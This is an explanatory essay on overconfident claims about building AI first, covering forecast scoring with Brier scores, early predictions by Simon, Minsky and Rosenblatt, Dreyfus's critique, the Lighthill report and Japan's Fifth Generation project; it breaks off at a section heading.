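# Overconfidence about being first to build advanced AI, and the record of groups who believed they had solved it

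## What it means to claim you will be first, and how to score the claim

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that can do what people need intelligence to do. Researchers have pursued it under that name since the mid-1950s, and in every decade since, some researchers, companies and governments have announced that they had solved the central problem or soon would. These announcements tend to treat three separate claims as one: "we know how to build it", "we will have it by this date" and "we will have it before our rivals". One claim can be true while another is false. For example, a group can know how to build something but never raise the money, or meet its own deadline but finish a year after a competitor.

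Psychologists divide overconfidence along almost the same lines. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three errors that earlier research had grouped under that one word. Overestimation means thinking you did better, or can do better, than is true, as when a student believes she got five quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement means ranking yourself too high against others, as when she thinks her score was the best in the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision means being too sure of an estimate. When researchers ask people for a range that they are 90% sure contains a number such as the length of the Nile, the ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

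Each claim about building AI risks one of these errors. Saying "we know how to build it" risks overestimation. In a January 2025 post quoted by TIME, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). Saying "by this date" risks overprecision. In May 2025, according to VentureBeat, an interviewer asked two leaders at Google whether AGI would arrive before or after 2030. Sergey Brin, the company's co-founder, answered "before", and Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, answered "just after". Their answers would be overprecise only if they put too narrow a range around their dates, and neither man gave a range. Saying "before our rivals" risks overplacement. Brin made this kind of claim in the same conversation when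 he said, "We fully intend that Gemini will be the very first AGI", referring to Google's family of AI models.

A group can make one of these errors without making the others. Moore and Healy found that on hard tasks people overestimate their own performance but rank themselves too low against others. Most people put themselves below the median at juggling and riding a unicycle, and in one study students gave themselves on average a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon. Moore and Healy suggest that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so both guesses end up closer to what they expected beforehand, especially the guess about others. Someone who expected to score 5 out of 10 and in fact scored 2 might guess 3 for herself and 4 for everyone else.

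Building a machine as capable as a person is extremely hard. If the pattern from laboratory quizzes carried over, AI groups would overestimate their own progress but still fear that they were behind. A public claim that a group will be first therefore needs another explanation. One possibility is selection, since groups that expect to lose have little reason to say so publicly. But the comparison is loose, because the quiz-takers did not choose their contest or have to raise money for it.

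The meaning of "how to build it" has also changed with the technology. In symbolic AI, programmers write down facts and rules in symbols, and the program draws inferences from them. For example, from "all birds have feathers" and "a wren is a bird", it derives that a wren has feathers. A neural network is a system of adjustable numerical connections, and nobody writes its rules. Instead, a training procedure repeatedly gives it examples, measures how far its output is from the right answer, and adjusts the connections to reduce the error. Today's leading AI uses neural networks, including large language models, which learn by predicting the next word in text. Confidence in either approach rests on extrapolation. Groups working with symbols usually cite what their rules already handle and expect more rules to handle the rest, while groups working with neural networks usually cite past improvement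 from more data and computing power and expect it to continue.

### A target that moves

Most recent claims are about being first to build AGI. Axios, in *Google leaders see AGI arriving around 2030* (2025), gave the common understanding of AGI as AI that matches or surpasses most human capabilities. Here it means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, and there is no agreed test for it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, and then to Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, who independently coined it in 2001.

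Definitions of AGI set very different bars. OpenAI's Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with tests adapted from human psychology, and scores OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. Hassabis sets a much higher bar, under which a system would have to do what the best human minds in history did, including Einstein and Mozart, so consistently that a team of experts would need a couple of months to find an obvious flaw. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) likewise requires a system to match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. A machine could meet OpenAI's definition years before it met Hassabis's, so two people who gave the same date for "AGI" could be making different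 predictions.

The definitions also measure different things, which makes claims harder to score than a disagreement about how high to set the bar. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed only where the definition counted task performance. It failed under definitions based on levels of capability, psychological test profiles and how efficiently a system learns new skills. The economic definitions gave no verdict because there was too little evidence about machines replacing workers. The individual verdicts should not carry much weight, because one person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and the models of late 2026 are far stronger than the ones tested. But the exercise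 does show that the same evidence about the same systems can lead to different verdicts under different definitions.

Some people think AGI already exists. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), Musser describes a 2023 essay in which Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that AGI had arrived, since language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, disagrees, arguing that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the whole internet first.

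Definitions can also change while a claim is outstanding, sometimes with money at stake. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, had an agreement with the company whose terms depended on when OpenAI achieved AGI. The programmer Simon Willison, drawing on press reports, writes that the 2023 version defined AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025 the two companies agreed to let an independent panel of experts decide whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. The Decoder reported that they dropped the clause in 2026. By that September, when OpenAI's president Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era", he was calling AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). A company can make its prediction come true by loosening the definition. Sceptics have changed the definition too. Musser observes that for decades,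 as programs mastered chess and then Go, the field redrew the line between human and machine to keep the two apart.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Scoring can be exact when a forecaster gives a probability. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Checking this takes many forecasts. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) checked 85 rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau and found that it rained half the time when forecasters put the chance at 80% or more.

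Brier also proposed the score that now bears his name. The version in common use, which the University of Virginia Library, in *A Brief on Brier Scores*, explains for beginners, is the average squared gap between each stated probability *f* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. A forecaster who is certain and right scores 0, one who is certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. (Brier's original formula adds the squared gaps for both "rain" and "no rain", which doubles these figures.) Because the gaps are squared, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she actually believes. Brier remarked that a forecaster is "fooling nobody but himself" if he tries to beat the system by writing down only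 zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

### Only one can be first

Unlike most forecasts, claims about being first constrain one another. If a single forecaster assigns each laboratory a chance of winning, those chances must sum to no more than 1, or exactly 1 once she includes the chance that nobody wins. When every laboratory forecasts only its own success, nobody checks the total. Similarly, Moore and Healy note in a footnote that most people can be above average if a few are very bad, but most people cannot be above the median.

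Suppose five labs are racing to build AGI and each says it has a 50% chance of getting there first. Their probabilities sum to 2.5, but only one lab can be first, so the sum should be no more than 1. If each lab had said 20%, the probabilities would have summed to exactly 1.

| Each lab says | Sum | Winner's score | Each loser's score | Mean if one lab wins | Mean if none wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
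| 50% | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

In the 20% row, the winner has a squared gap of 0.8² = 0.64 and each of the four losers has one of 0.2² = 0.04, so the average is (0.64 + 4 × 0.04) / 5 = 0.16. If one of the labs is going to win and they all state the same number, 20% gives them the best average score. Any other number raises the average by the square of its distance from 20%. At 50%, the increase is 0.3² = 0.09, which takes the score from 0.16 to 0.25.

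So we can tell before anyone has won that the group as a whole is overconfident, but not which lab is wrong. Perhaps one lab really did have a 50% chance, in which case its claim was perfectly calibrated and the other four, which claimed a total of 200%, had at most a 50% chance between them. The result won't settle this either, because a lab that said 50% and won scores better than if it had said 20%, whether it had good reason for its confidence or was lucky.

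Calibrated rivals' stated chances of being first can sum to no more than 1 on average over many races, but they can exceed 1 in a single race because rivals know different things. For example, two evenly matched labs might each learn privately whether their latest experiment went well, as half of all experiments do. If exactly one experiment went well, that lab wins; otherwise a coin toss decides. A lab with good news should say 75%, because it will win about three in four such races. When both labs have good news, their honest, well-calibrated numbers sum to 1.5. When both have bad news, the numbers sum to 0.5, and the long-run average is 1. Private information justifies a sum above 1 less well once the labs can read each other's statements, since a lab that hears four competitors each say 50% has learned something about its own chances.

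The limit applies only to coming first. Five labs could each have a 90% chance of building AGI by 2035, since all five could succeed. In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This is a chance of succeeding, so several projects could meet the condition at once, though only one could have a better-than-even chance of being first.

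### Scoring claims made in words

Altman, Brin and Hassabis gave no probabilities in the statements quoted above, and people making such claims usually don't. A Brier score requires a probability, and if we made one up for a speaker, the score would mostly reflect our own guess. Claims made in words need cruder rules that apply equally to a boast from 1957 and one from 2026.

1. Take the exact words, with their conditions. "We fully intend" is weaker than "we will", and "given enough funding" is part of the claim. The goal means whatever the speaker meant by it at the time.
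2. Find the deadline. A claim without one can never fail, so it deserves little credit for not having failed.
3. Compare the claim with the state of the world on that date, and judge know-how, timing and rank separately when a sentence mixes them.
4. If the claim missed its deadline, ask whether it came true later, how much later, and by whose method.

A prediction that comes true late should be scored separately on whether the thing could be done, when, and how. Suppose a group promises in 1960 that hand-written rules will give it a good translation program by 1965, but good programs arrive only half a century later and use neural networks. The group was right that a machine could translate, but wrong about the date and wrong to think it knew how. Listing its prediction among those that "came true in the end" would hide that last mistake. The same rules should apply to predictions that something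 could not be done, or not for a century.

A claim Elon Musk made in March 2026 shows how to apply these rules. He wrote of his AI company that "xAI will catch up this year and then exceed them all", by a huge distance, within three years, according to Mint's *Days after sweeping layoffs, Elon Musk vows xAI will match rivals Google*. These are two claims about rank, with deadlines at the end of 2026 and in the spring of 2029. He attached no conditions and did not say what would count as catching up, though the post he was answering had put xAI seven months behind Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In July Musk conceded that Anthropic was in front and added "I was clearly wrong", Zimmermann (2026) reported in *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*. The concession is good evidence of where xAI stood that month, but it does not settle either claim because neither deadline had passed.

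## The founders of AI and their ten-year predictions, 1956–1973

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from an August 1955 proposal in which John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Existing computers might be too slow and too small, they wrote, "but the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity". They thought they lacked the right programs. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who quotes this passage in *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"*, points out that the world then had only a handful of digital computers, none with more than a few tens of kilobytes of memory.

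### The Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver

Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw of the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh soon had what looked like the right kind of program, the Logic Theorist, which found proofs in symbolic logic. It started from a few axioms and rules of inference. One rule, substitution, allowed it to replace every p in "(p or p) implies p" with "p or q". To prove a statement, it worked backward. It looked for an axiom or earlier theorem from which the statement would follow, then tried to prove whatever was still missing.

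*Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) describes the main test. The researchers gave the program the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. It proved 38 of them. About half of the proofs took less than a minute each, and a few took between 15 and 45 minutes. The order of the theorems mattered a great deal because the program stored each one it proved and could reuse it. It proved theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds with all the earlier theorems in memory and in fifteen minutes with the axioms and one helpful theorem, but it failed with only the axioms.

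Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that trying every possible proof would take hundreds or thousands of years on theorems that their program, the Logic Theorist, proved in minutes. They credited the difference to heuristics, rules of thumb that shorten a search without guaranteeing an answer, and they believed that people solve problems in the same way. Much of their later confidence rested on this belief, because if the program succeeded by searching as people do, they had learned something about thinking in general. But exhaustive search was a poor comparison. Hubert Dreyfus noted in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) that the logician Hao Wang had written a program that used no heuristics and proved all 52 of their test theorems in under five minutes. Elementary logic has an efficient systematic method, so the Logic Theorist's success there was poor evidence about problems that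 have none.

The three men intended their next program, the General Problem Solver, to work on any problem that a person could put into the right form. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *General Problem Solver (GPS)*, the program needed a set of states, operators that change one state into another, a procedure for finding differences between the current state and the goal, and a table matching each difference with operators that might reduce it. Newell and Simon called the method means-ends analysis. The program picks a difference and looks up an operator. If something prevents it from applying the operator, it makes removing that obstacle a smaller goal and repeats the process.

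The Tower of Hanoi puzzle is small enough to follow by hand. Three disks of different sizes are stacked on the left of three pegs, and the goal is to move the whole stack to the right peg. Only the top disk on a peg can move, and it can't go on top of a smaller disk. Anderson (1993) gives these rules in terms of operators.

1. The large disk is on the wrong peg. Moving it to the right peg would fix that, but the other two are on top of it. New goal: get both of them onto the middle peg.
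2. The medium disk can't move while the small one covers it. So the small disk goes to the right peg, the medium disk goes to the middle, and the small disk goes on top of the medium one.
3. The large disk is now free and goes to the right peg.
4. The medium disk is still on the wrong peg, under the small one. The small disk goes to the left peg, the medium disk goes to the right, and the small disk follows it.

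That makes seven moves, the fewest possible. In step 2 the small disk moves to the right peg, where it must eventually finish, and then leaves it again. A program that accepted only moves toward the final arrangement would get stuck because it could not take the disk off that peg, but means-ends analysis allows the move because it serves a smaller goal.

The puzzle is easy for the method because somebody has already decided that the largest disk matters most. Goldwater, in *Cognitive Modeling*, breaks it down in the same order, and after that the rest is nearly automatic. When nobody can rank the differences this way, the program has to search, and the possibilities multiply. Seymour Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, took 30 as a plausible average number of legal moves in a chess position and 7 in checkers. Looking *n* moves ahead means considering about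 30ⁿ sequences in chess and 7ⁿ in checkers. Six moves ahead, there are 729 million sequences in chess and about 118,000 in checkers; ten moves ahead, there are 590 trillion and 282 million. RAND's computer, which ran the Logic Theorist, performed about 15,000 operations a second. Even at an unrealistically low one operation per sequence, it would have needed thirteen and a half hours to look six moves ahead in chess and about 1,250 years to look ten moves ahead.

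Heuristics were supposed to prune this tree, but Newell had seen by 1955 that pruning can remove the best move. Giving up a queen, for example, is usually a blunder but occasionally wins the game. A program will miss some wins if it never considers the sacrifice, but it will waste most of its time if it always does. Dreyfus reported that nobody had found rules that avoided both problems. He also quoted a 1962 paper in which Newell admitted that most of the difficulties in organising these programs, especially the General Problem Solver, were at least partly unsolved. According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Allen Newell* (2024), Newell concentrated increasingly on overcoming the programs' "limitations and inflexibilities", work that went on for thirty years.

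### Four predictions for 1967

On 14 November 1957, Simon addressed the banquet of an operations research conference in Pittsburgh. He and Newell had prepared the talk together and published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Simon told his audience that "we now have the elements of a theory" of heuristic problem solving, and that intuition, insight and learning were no longer exclusive to humans. He called these very strong assertions and warned that successful examples were still very few. His evidence included a program that learned to tell one letter from another, a computer that played a fair game of checkers, and the Logic Theorist. The blog Conversable Economist reprints long extracts from the talk.

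He then made four predictions for the next ten years, all about know-how and timing. He said that "a digital computer" would do these things, but did not say who would build or program it.

Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion by 1967 unless the rules barred it from competing. In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat the program by Newell, Shaw and Simon in 35 moves, and Dreyfus wrote that it had not improved in the five years after that. By the deadline Richard Greenblatt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had a much better program. Papert, who was defending Simon, called it strong in January 1968 but acknowledged that some people still played better, so the prediction had failed. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. The title was not at stake, though Simon's condition about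 the rules arguably covers that. Deep Blue's method is a bigger problem for Simon, because it searched around 200 million positions a second on special chips, which is much closer to brute force than to the selective search that he and Newell thought was the secret of intelligence.

The prediction about mathematics was that a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". The Logic Theorist's theorems were decades old, so they did not count as new. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, who had written a program for school geometry, said that almost no expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. Dreyfus called this the first such prediction with a deadline short enough for it to have already failed completely. The closest result by 1967 was a lemma in lattice theory, an area of abstract algebra, which a program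 called SAM proved in 1966 with guidance from mathematicians. The lemma was new but probably not important. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. Anyone who counts that as important can date the prediction's success to 1996. By 2026 AI was proving major open conjectures, so importance was no longer in dispute. A strict reader could still object that "discover" means thinking of the theorem as well as proving it.

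The music prediction is the hardest to score. It was that a computer would write music "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value". Simon could already point to the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois, whose compositions a "competent judge" had told him were aesthetically interesting, but this was only one person's opinion, and weaker praise than the prediction required. There is no sign that critics in general had accepted computer music in this way by 1967. Thirty years later, at a concert in Oregon, an audience took a piece by David Cope's composing program for genuine Bach. That was impressive, but the program worked by analysing and recombining Bach's own music, and fooling an audience is not quite what Simon described. It seems better not to assign a date to this prediction's fulfilment.

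Simon's remaining prediction was that psychologists would write most of their theories as computer programs, or as "qualitative statements" about what such programs are like. (Conversable Economist's version stops at "qualitative statements", which would have made the prediction already true, since psychologists had always stated most of their theories in words.) By 1967 it had plainly failed. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, looked through the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, where they expected to find early converts. As late as 1969, the Center was running no simulations of thinking. In 1965–66 its computer was in use for an average of 83 hours a week, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. Simon recalled that he and his colleagues at Carnegie tried to recruit some of the younger people in the psychology department, but most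 of them "did not become believers". Psychologists took up the idea of thought as computation in the late 1970s, when they got computers of their own. A weak form of the prediction therefore came true about ten years late, but most theories in psychology as a whole still don't concern programs.

None of the four predictions had come true by the deadline. Richard Bellman, a mathematician at RAND, had objected within months of the talk in a letter to the journal, *On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell* (Bellman, 1958). He offered would-be prophets a "Principle of Optimism": "Never make negative predictions." The joke has a point, because a single success refutes a prediction that something will never happen, while a prediction that it will happen can be refuted only if it includes a date, as Simon's did.

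Bellman also thought it "irresponsible" to speak of machines that think, learn and create without defining the words. In their *Reply* (1958), Simon and Newell listed his charges as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" and answered each one. Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount that they said they used "think", "learn" and "create" in exactly the sense that applies to humans. That makes it hard to defend the talk by supposing that they meant the words in a weaker, technical sense.

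Simon never retracted his four predictions. In September 1998, sixteen months after Deep Blue's victory, William Rapaport of the University at Buffalo emailed him to ask where he had published the one about chess. Simon replied that he considered the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that, in the equivalent position, he would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon 1998). "Some people never seem to learn," he added. He has a case if success means having seen what computers could eventually do, though few people in 1957 would have granted him even that. But he had predicted that all four would come true within ten years, based on a few programs that worked on easy problems.

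### What Simon and Minsky did and didn't say

In 1960 Simon made his most quoted forecast, that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who looked up many early forecasts in their original context for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, thinks people exaggerate this one. The passage is about which jobs people would still have, and Simon expected them to keep a comparative advantage in work such as driving earth-moving equipment over rough ground, some kinds of problem solving, and services that need face-to-face contact.

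The context changes the meaning of Simon's forecast about jobs more than that of his technical claim. Comparative advantage concerns what each party does *relatively* well, so people could keep some jobs even if machines could do all of them. But Simon also wrote that "technologically" machines would be able to do any work, and his economic argument does not qualify that claim. In 1980 there was still work that machines could not do. It would be wrong to quote him as predicting that nobody would have a job by then, but fair to say that he badly overestimated the machines.

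The evidence that Minsky made his most famous prediction is weaker. In 1970 a *Life* article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at Stanford, quoted him as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. Minsky denied saying it, wrote a long rebuttal, and called the quotation "made up" in an interview published in 1997. Muehlhauser gives good reasons to distrust the article. Darrach misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and described the robot as almost ready to explore the moon, though it had trouble with straight corridors. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context.

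Minsky's account of what he did believe at the time is uncertain too. He remembered agreeing with McCarthy that an intelligent machine might take from four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of him endorsing that range dates from 1981, long after the early optimism had faded. The *Life* quotation is best left out of the count, and it isn't needed, because Minsky had written in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". A generation is vague, but it can't reasonably mean later than the late 1990s, and the problem was not substantially solved by then.

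The British mathematician I. J. Good gave ranges with his guesses, which makes them more useful for judging overprecision. In 1959 he thought a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half (roughly 1972 to 1989), if it came within a century at all. In 1962 he guessed that the explosion of progress following such a machine would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent" machine, one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, in about 1994, give or take ten years. This range was later and wider than his 1959 one, but still too narrow, since nobody had built such a machine by 2004.

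### Dreyfus and the limits of digital computers

The philosopher Dreyfus wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for RAND, where Newell and Shaw had built their programs. He saw quick early success followed by unexpected trouble throughout the field. Machine translation was the most expensive case. Programmers had easily made mechanical dictionaries, and five US government agencies spent about $16 million over the next ten years trying to progress from these to good translation. The programs still could not reliably choose a word's correct meaning from its context. Researchers called these results progress toward the goal. Dreyfus replied that, by that standard, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward the moon. Later critics called this kind of reasoning the first-step fallacy.

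Dreyfus's explanation was that people and programs work differently. A chess player whom Simon had recorded thinking aloud first noticed that a rook was undefended, and only then worked through the moves. Dreyfus argued that the whole position had drawn the player's attention to the rook without his checking every piece, much as people become aware of a ticking clock when it stops. He thought programs could work through the moves but could not notice the rook in this way. He also compared a record of the General Problem Solver's steps with those of a person on the same logic problem. The person went back and corrected an earlier step, and Newell and Simon conceded that nothing in the program corresponded to this.

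He concluded from this that digital computers could handle logic, tic-tac-toe and checkers, could handle chess and Go only to a small extent, and could not handle ordinary language or ill-defined problems at all. He wrote that the boundary of what they could do "is near". He thought real progress on language and ill-defined problems would need "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only example.

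Dreyfus's argument went wrong on chess almost at once. He had written that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Papert then arranged for him to play Greenblatt's program, which beat him soundly. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about 1965, not making a prediction. That is fair for that one sentence, and Papert admitted that he was scoring a debating point. But Dreyfus had also claimed that the boundary was near, which was a prediction, and the program had passed the level at which he had described the field as stuck.

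Papert's better objection was that Dreyfus ignored quantity. Dreyfus treated whether computers could play chess as a yes-or-no question, and drew conclusions about every possible digital computer from the "puny machines of the first decade" without asking what a machine a thousand or a million times larger might do. Papert also caught him quoting unfairly. For example, Dreyfus mocked the mathematician Norbert Wiener for saying that chess programs matched textbook play into the middle game, but left out the next sentence, where Wiener said the programs committed absurdities when they went wrong.

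Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, but after reading the original he found that Dreyfus had been largely right about the programs of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. That seems correct. Dreyfus saw that rules and selective search, which worked on puzzles, would not work on everyday language, and nearly everyone who built such programs was slower to see it. His mistake was to extend this conclusion to digital computers in general. Muehlhauser notes that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant a computer running symbolic programs. Today's language models run on digital computers, and they translate well and handle ambiguous sentences. They are neural networks rather than symbolic programs, and neural networks already existed in a simple form when Dreyfus was writing.

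### The Perceptron

In July 1958, Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, demonstrated the Perceptron to reporters with funding from the US Navy. The Perceptron multiplied each input, such as the brightness of one spot in an image, by an adjustable weight, added up the results and answered yes if the total passed a threshold. After a wrong answer, a learning rule shifted the weights toward giving the right answer. In the demonstration, a large IBM computer simulating the Perceptron learned to tell left from right after about fifty attempts.

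*The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected Rosenblatt's machine eventually to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". People often misattribute those words to Rosenblatt, who claimed in the article that the machine would be the first device to think as the human brain does. The report also said that a machine able to read and write would be ready in about a year, and that later ones would recognise people, call out their names and instantly translate speech.

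The one-year promise failed. In 1969 Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what simple networks could not do. In the easiest example, no choice of weights lets a network with a single layer of adjustable weights answer yes when exactly one of two inputs is on and no otherwise. Each input alone has to push the total past the threshold, so both together push it further past, when the answer should be no. A second layer solves the problem, but researchers had no good general way to train one, and Minsky and Papert wrote that they expected the extension to more layers to be "sterile". Muehlhauser quotes a standard textbook's account that funding for neural network research then "dwindled to almost nothing".

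In the 1980s, researchers developed backpropagation, a practical way to train networks with several layers. Brooks recounts that much deeper networks worked well only after decades of faster computers and some further technical changes. Those networks now recognise faces and translate speech, about half a century after the newspaper said that Perceptrons would. Rosenblatt was wrong about the date, and his learning rule was not enough, but he was right that machines would get these abilities by adjusting connections from examples. Newell and Simon had better results at the time, but Rosenblatt's approach eventually worked better for recognition and translation.

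Shannon's prediction was the closest on timing. In 1963 he wrote that modelling the brain's network of nerve cells had "a long-range future", but that he did not expect spectacular results within "the next decade or two" without a breakthrough in knowledge of the nervous system.

### The Lighthill report and the funding cuts

Funders had begun to lose patience before *Perceptrons* appeared. In 1966 an advisory committee told the US government that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it. The government cancelled its funding for translation projects.

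Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, to review AI. In his 1973 report, he concluded that "in no part of the field" had discoveries produced the major impact that researchers had promised. He blamed the combinatorial explosion, the same multiplying of possibilities that had stopped the chess programs, and thought that researchers had underestimated it because they tested their methods on small problems. He was kinder to industrial automation and computer models of the brain, and mainly criticized the work on general-purpose robots that was supposed to connect the two. According to one of the histories Muehlhauser quotes, the British government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities.

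American funding fell at about the same time, partly because of broken promises and partly because Congress had passed the Mansfield Amendment, which required the Pentagon's research agency, the largest funder of American AI, to favour projects with a military purpose over basic research. In a 1972 survey, 27% of the computer scientists still expected adult human-level intelligence within twenty years. The slump may also have been shorter than is usually thought. Nils Nilsson, who worked on Shakey and later wrote a history of AI, dated the start of the field's "boomtimes" to about 1975. By then many researchers had turned from general problem solvers to expert systems, which applied specialists' rules in one narrow field and brought in money from government and industry.

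## Japan's Fifth Generation project and the response to it, 1981–1993

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) invited foreign computer scientists to Tokyo to hear about its ten-year plan to build a new kind of computer, one that would reason with stored knowledge, much as expert systems did, and understand ordinary speech. The planners called it the fifth generation, after four generations built from vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and much denser integrated circuits. By the end of 1983 the United States and Britain had both announced large programmes in reply. Garvey (2020) argues in *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race* that the Japanese announcement set off a race that lasted more than a decade.

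### What the planners promised

MITI organised the planning committee, which brought together professors, government researchers and engineers from companies such as Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC. Its targets appear in JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981). (JIPDEC was a computing association with government and industry support.) The committee planned to finish prototypes by 1990 and set these goals, among others:

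- Translation: a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy, with people correcting the rest, at no more than 30% of the cost of human translation.
- Dictation: a typewriter that takes speech, handles 10,000 words and corrects its own errors.
- Question answering: at least 10,000 rules of inference, covering a variety of professional fields.
- Speed: 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second, against 10,000 to 100,000 on existing machines.

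These goals have numbers and a date, so they are much easier to score than most claims about AI. The committee's general statements were vaguer and bolder. It expected the new systems' intelligence to "approach that of a human being", and thought that robots in the 1990s would have senses and intelligence close to ours. It also said that the project would give Japan a leading role in world computer technology, along with "bargaining power", and that it was time to stop playing "catch-up" with more advanced countries.

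The planners knew that machine translation had disappointed one generation of researchers, and they admitted that AI programs still worked only with small vocabularies and narrow subjects. Of the several reasons they gave, they thought the most serious was that computers were too slow. McCarthy, Minsky and their colleagues had argued in 1955 that speed was not the main obstacle. If the Japanese committee was right, better hardware would remove most of the difficulty, and Japanese companies were very good at hardware.

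### Facts, rules and a thousand processors

The committee bet on logic programming, which uses the facts and rules of symbolic AI as a programming language. In Prolog, the European language that the project started with, a small program looks like this:

```
parent(aiko, ben).
parent(ben, chie).
parent(ben, dai).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).

?- grandparent(aiko, Who).
```

The first three lines are facts: Aiko is a parent of Ben, and Ben is a parent of Chie and Dai. The fourth is a rule: X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. The last line is a query for Aiko's grandchildren. The computer matches the query with the rule, looks for a child of Aiko, finds Ben, then looks for Ben's children and finds Chie and Dai. The programmer never told it to search in that order. JIPDEC's planners estimated that each such inference took an ordinary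 computer 100 to 1,000 instructions, so they wanted machines built to make inferences directly.

They also wanted about a thousand processors working at once. Ordinary computers carried out one instruction at a time, but a logical search often splits into branches. To find Aiko's grandchildren, for example, five processors could each look for the children of one of her five children.

Combining logic with parallel processing was harder than it looked. When Prolog reaches a dead end, it goes back and tries the next rule, and it was not designed for many processors. According to Kahaner's *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (1993), Koichi Furukawa, who had helped to plan the project, called Prolog's lack of concurrency a serious problem. His colleague Ueda solved it with a new language, GHC, in which the computer tests a condition attached to each rule, commits to a rule whose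 condition holds, and never goes back. That made it easier to spread the work over many processors, but programmers lost Prolog's automatic search for alternatives, which had been one of its attractions.

Faster hardware would also have helped less than the targets suggest. The fastest machine in the plan would have been up to 100,000 times as fast as existing ones. In a search with 30 possibilities at each step, Papert's estimate for chess, a computer 1,000 times as fast can look only two steps further ahead in the same time, and one 100,000 times as fast can look three steps further.

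McCarthy visited the project's laboratory, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), in its early days. In *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck*, McCarthy (1983) called building parallel logic machines "a straightforward engineering task" and had little doubt that this part would succeed. He was much less sure about intelligence, since common sense needed scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he asked who at ICOT was working on common sense, the answer was "no-one".

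### How the plan became a threat

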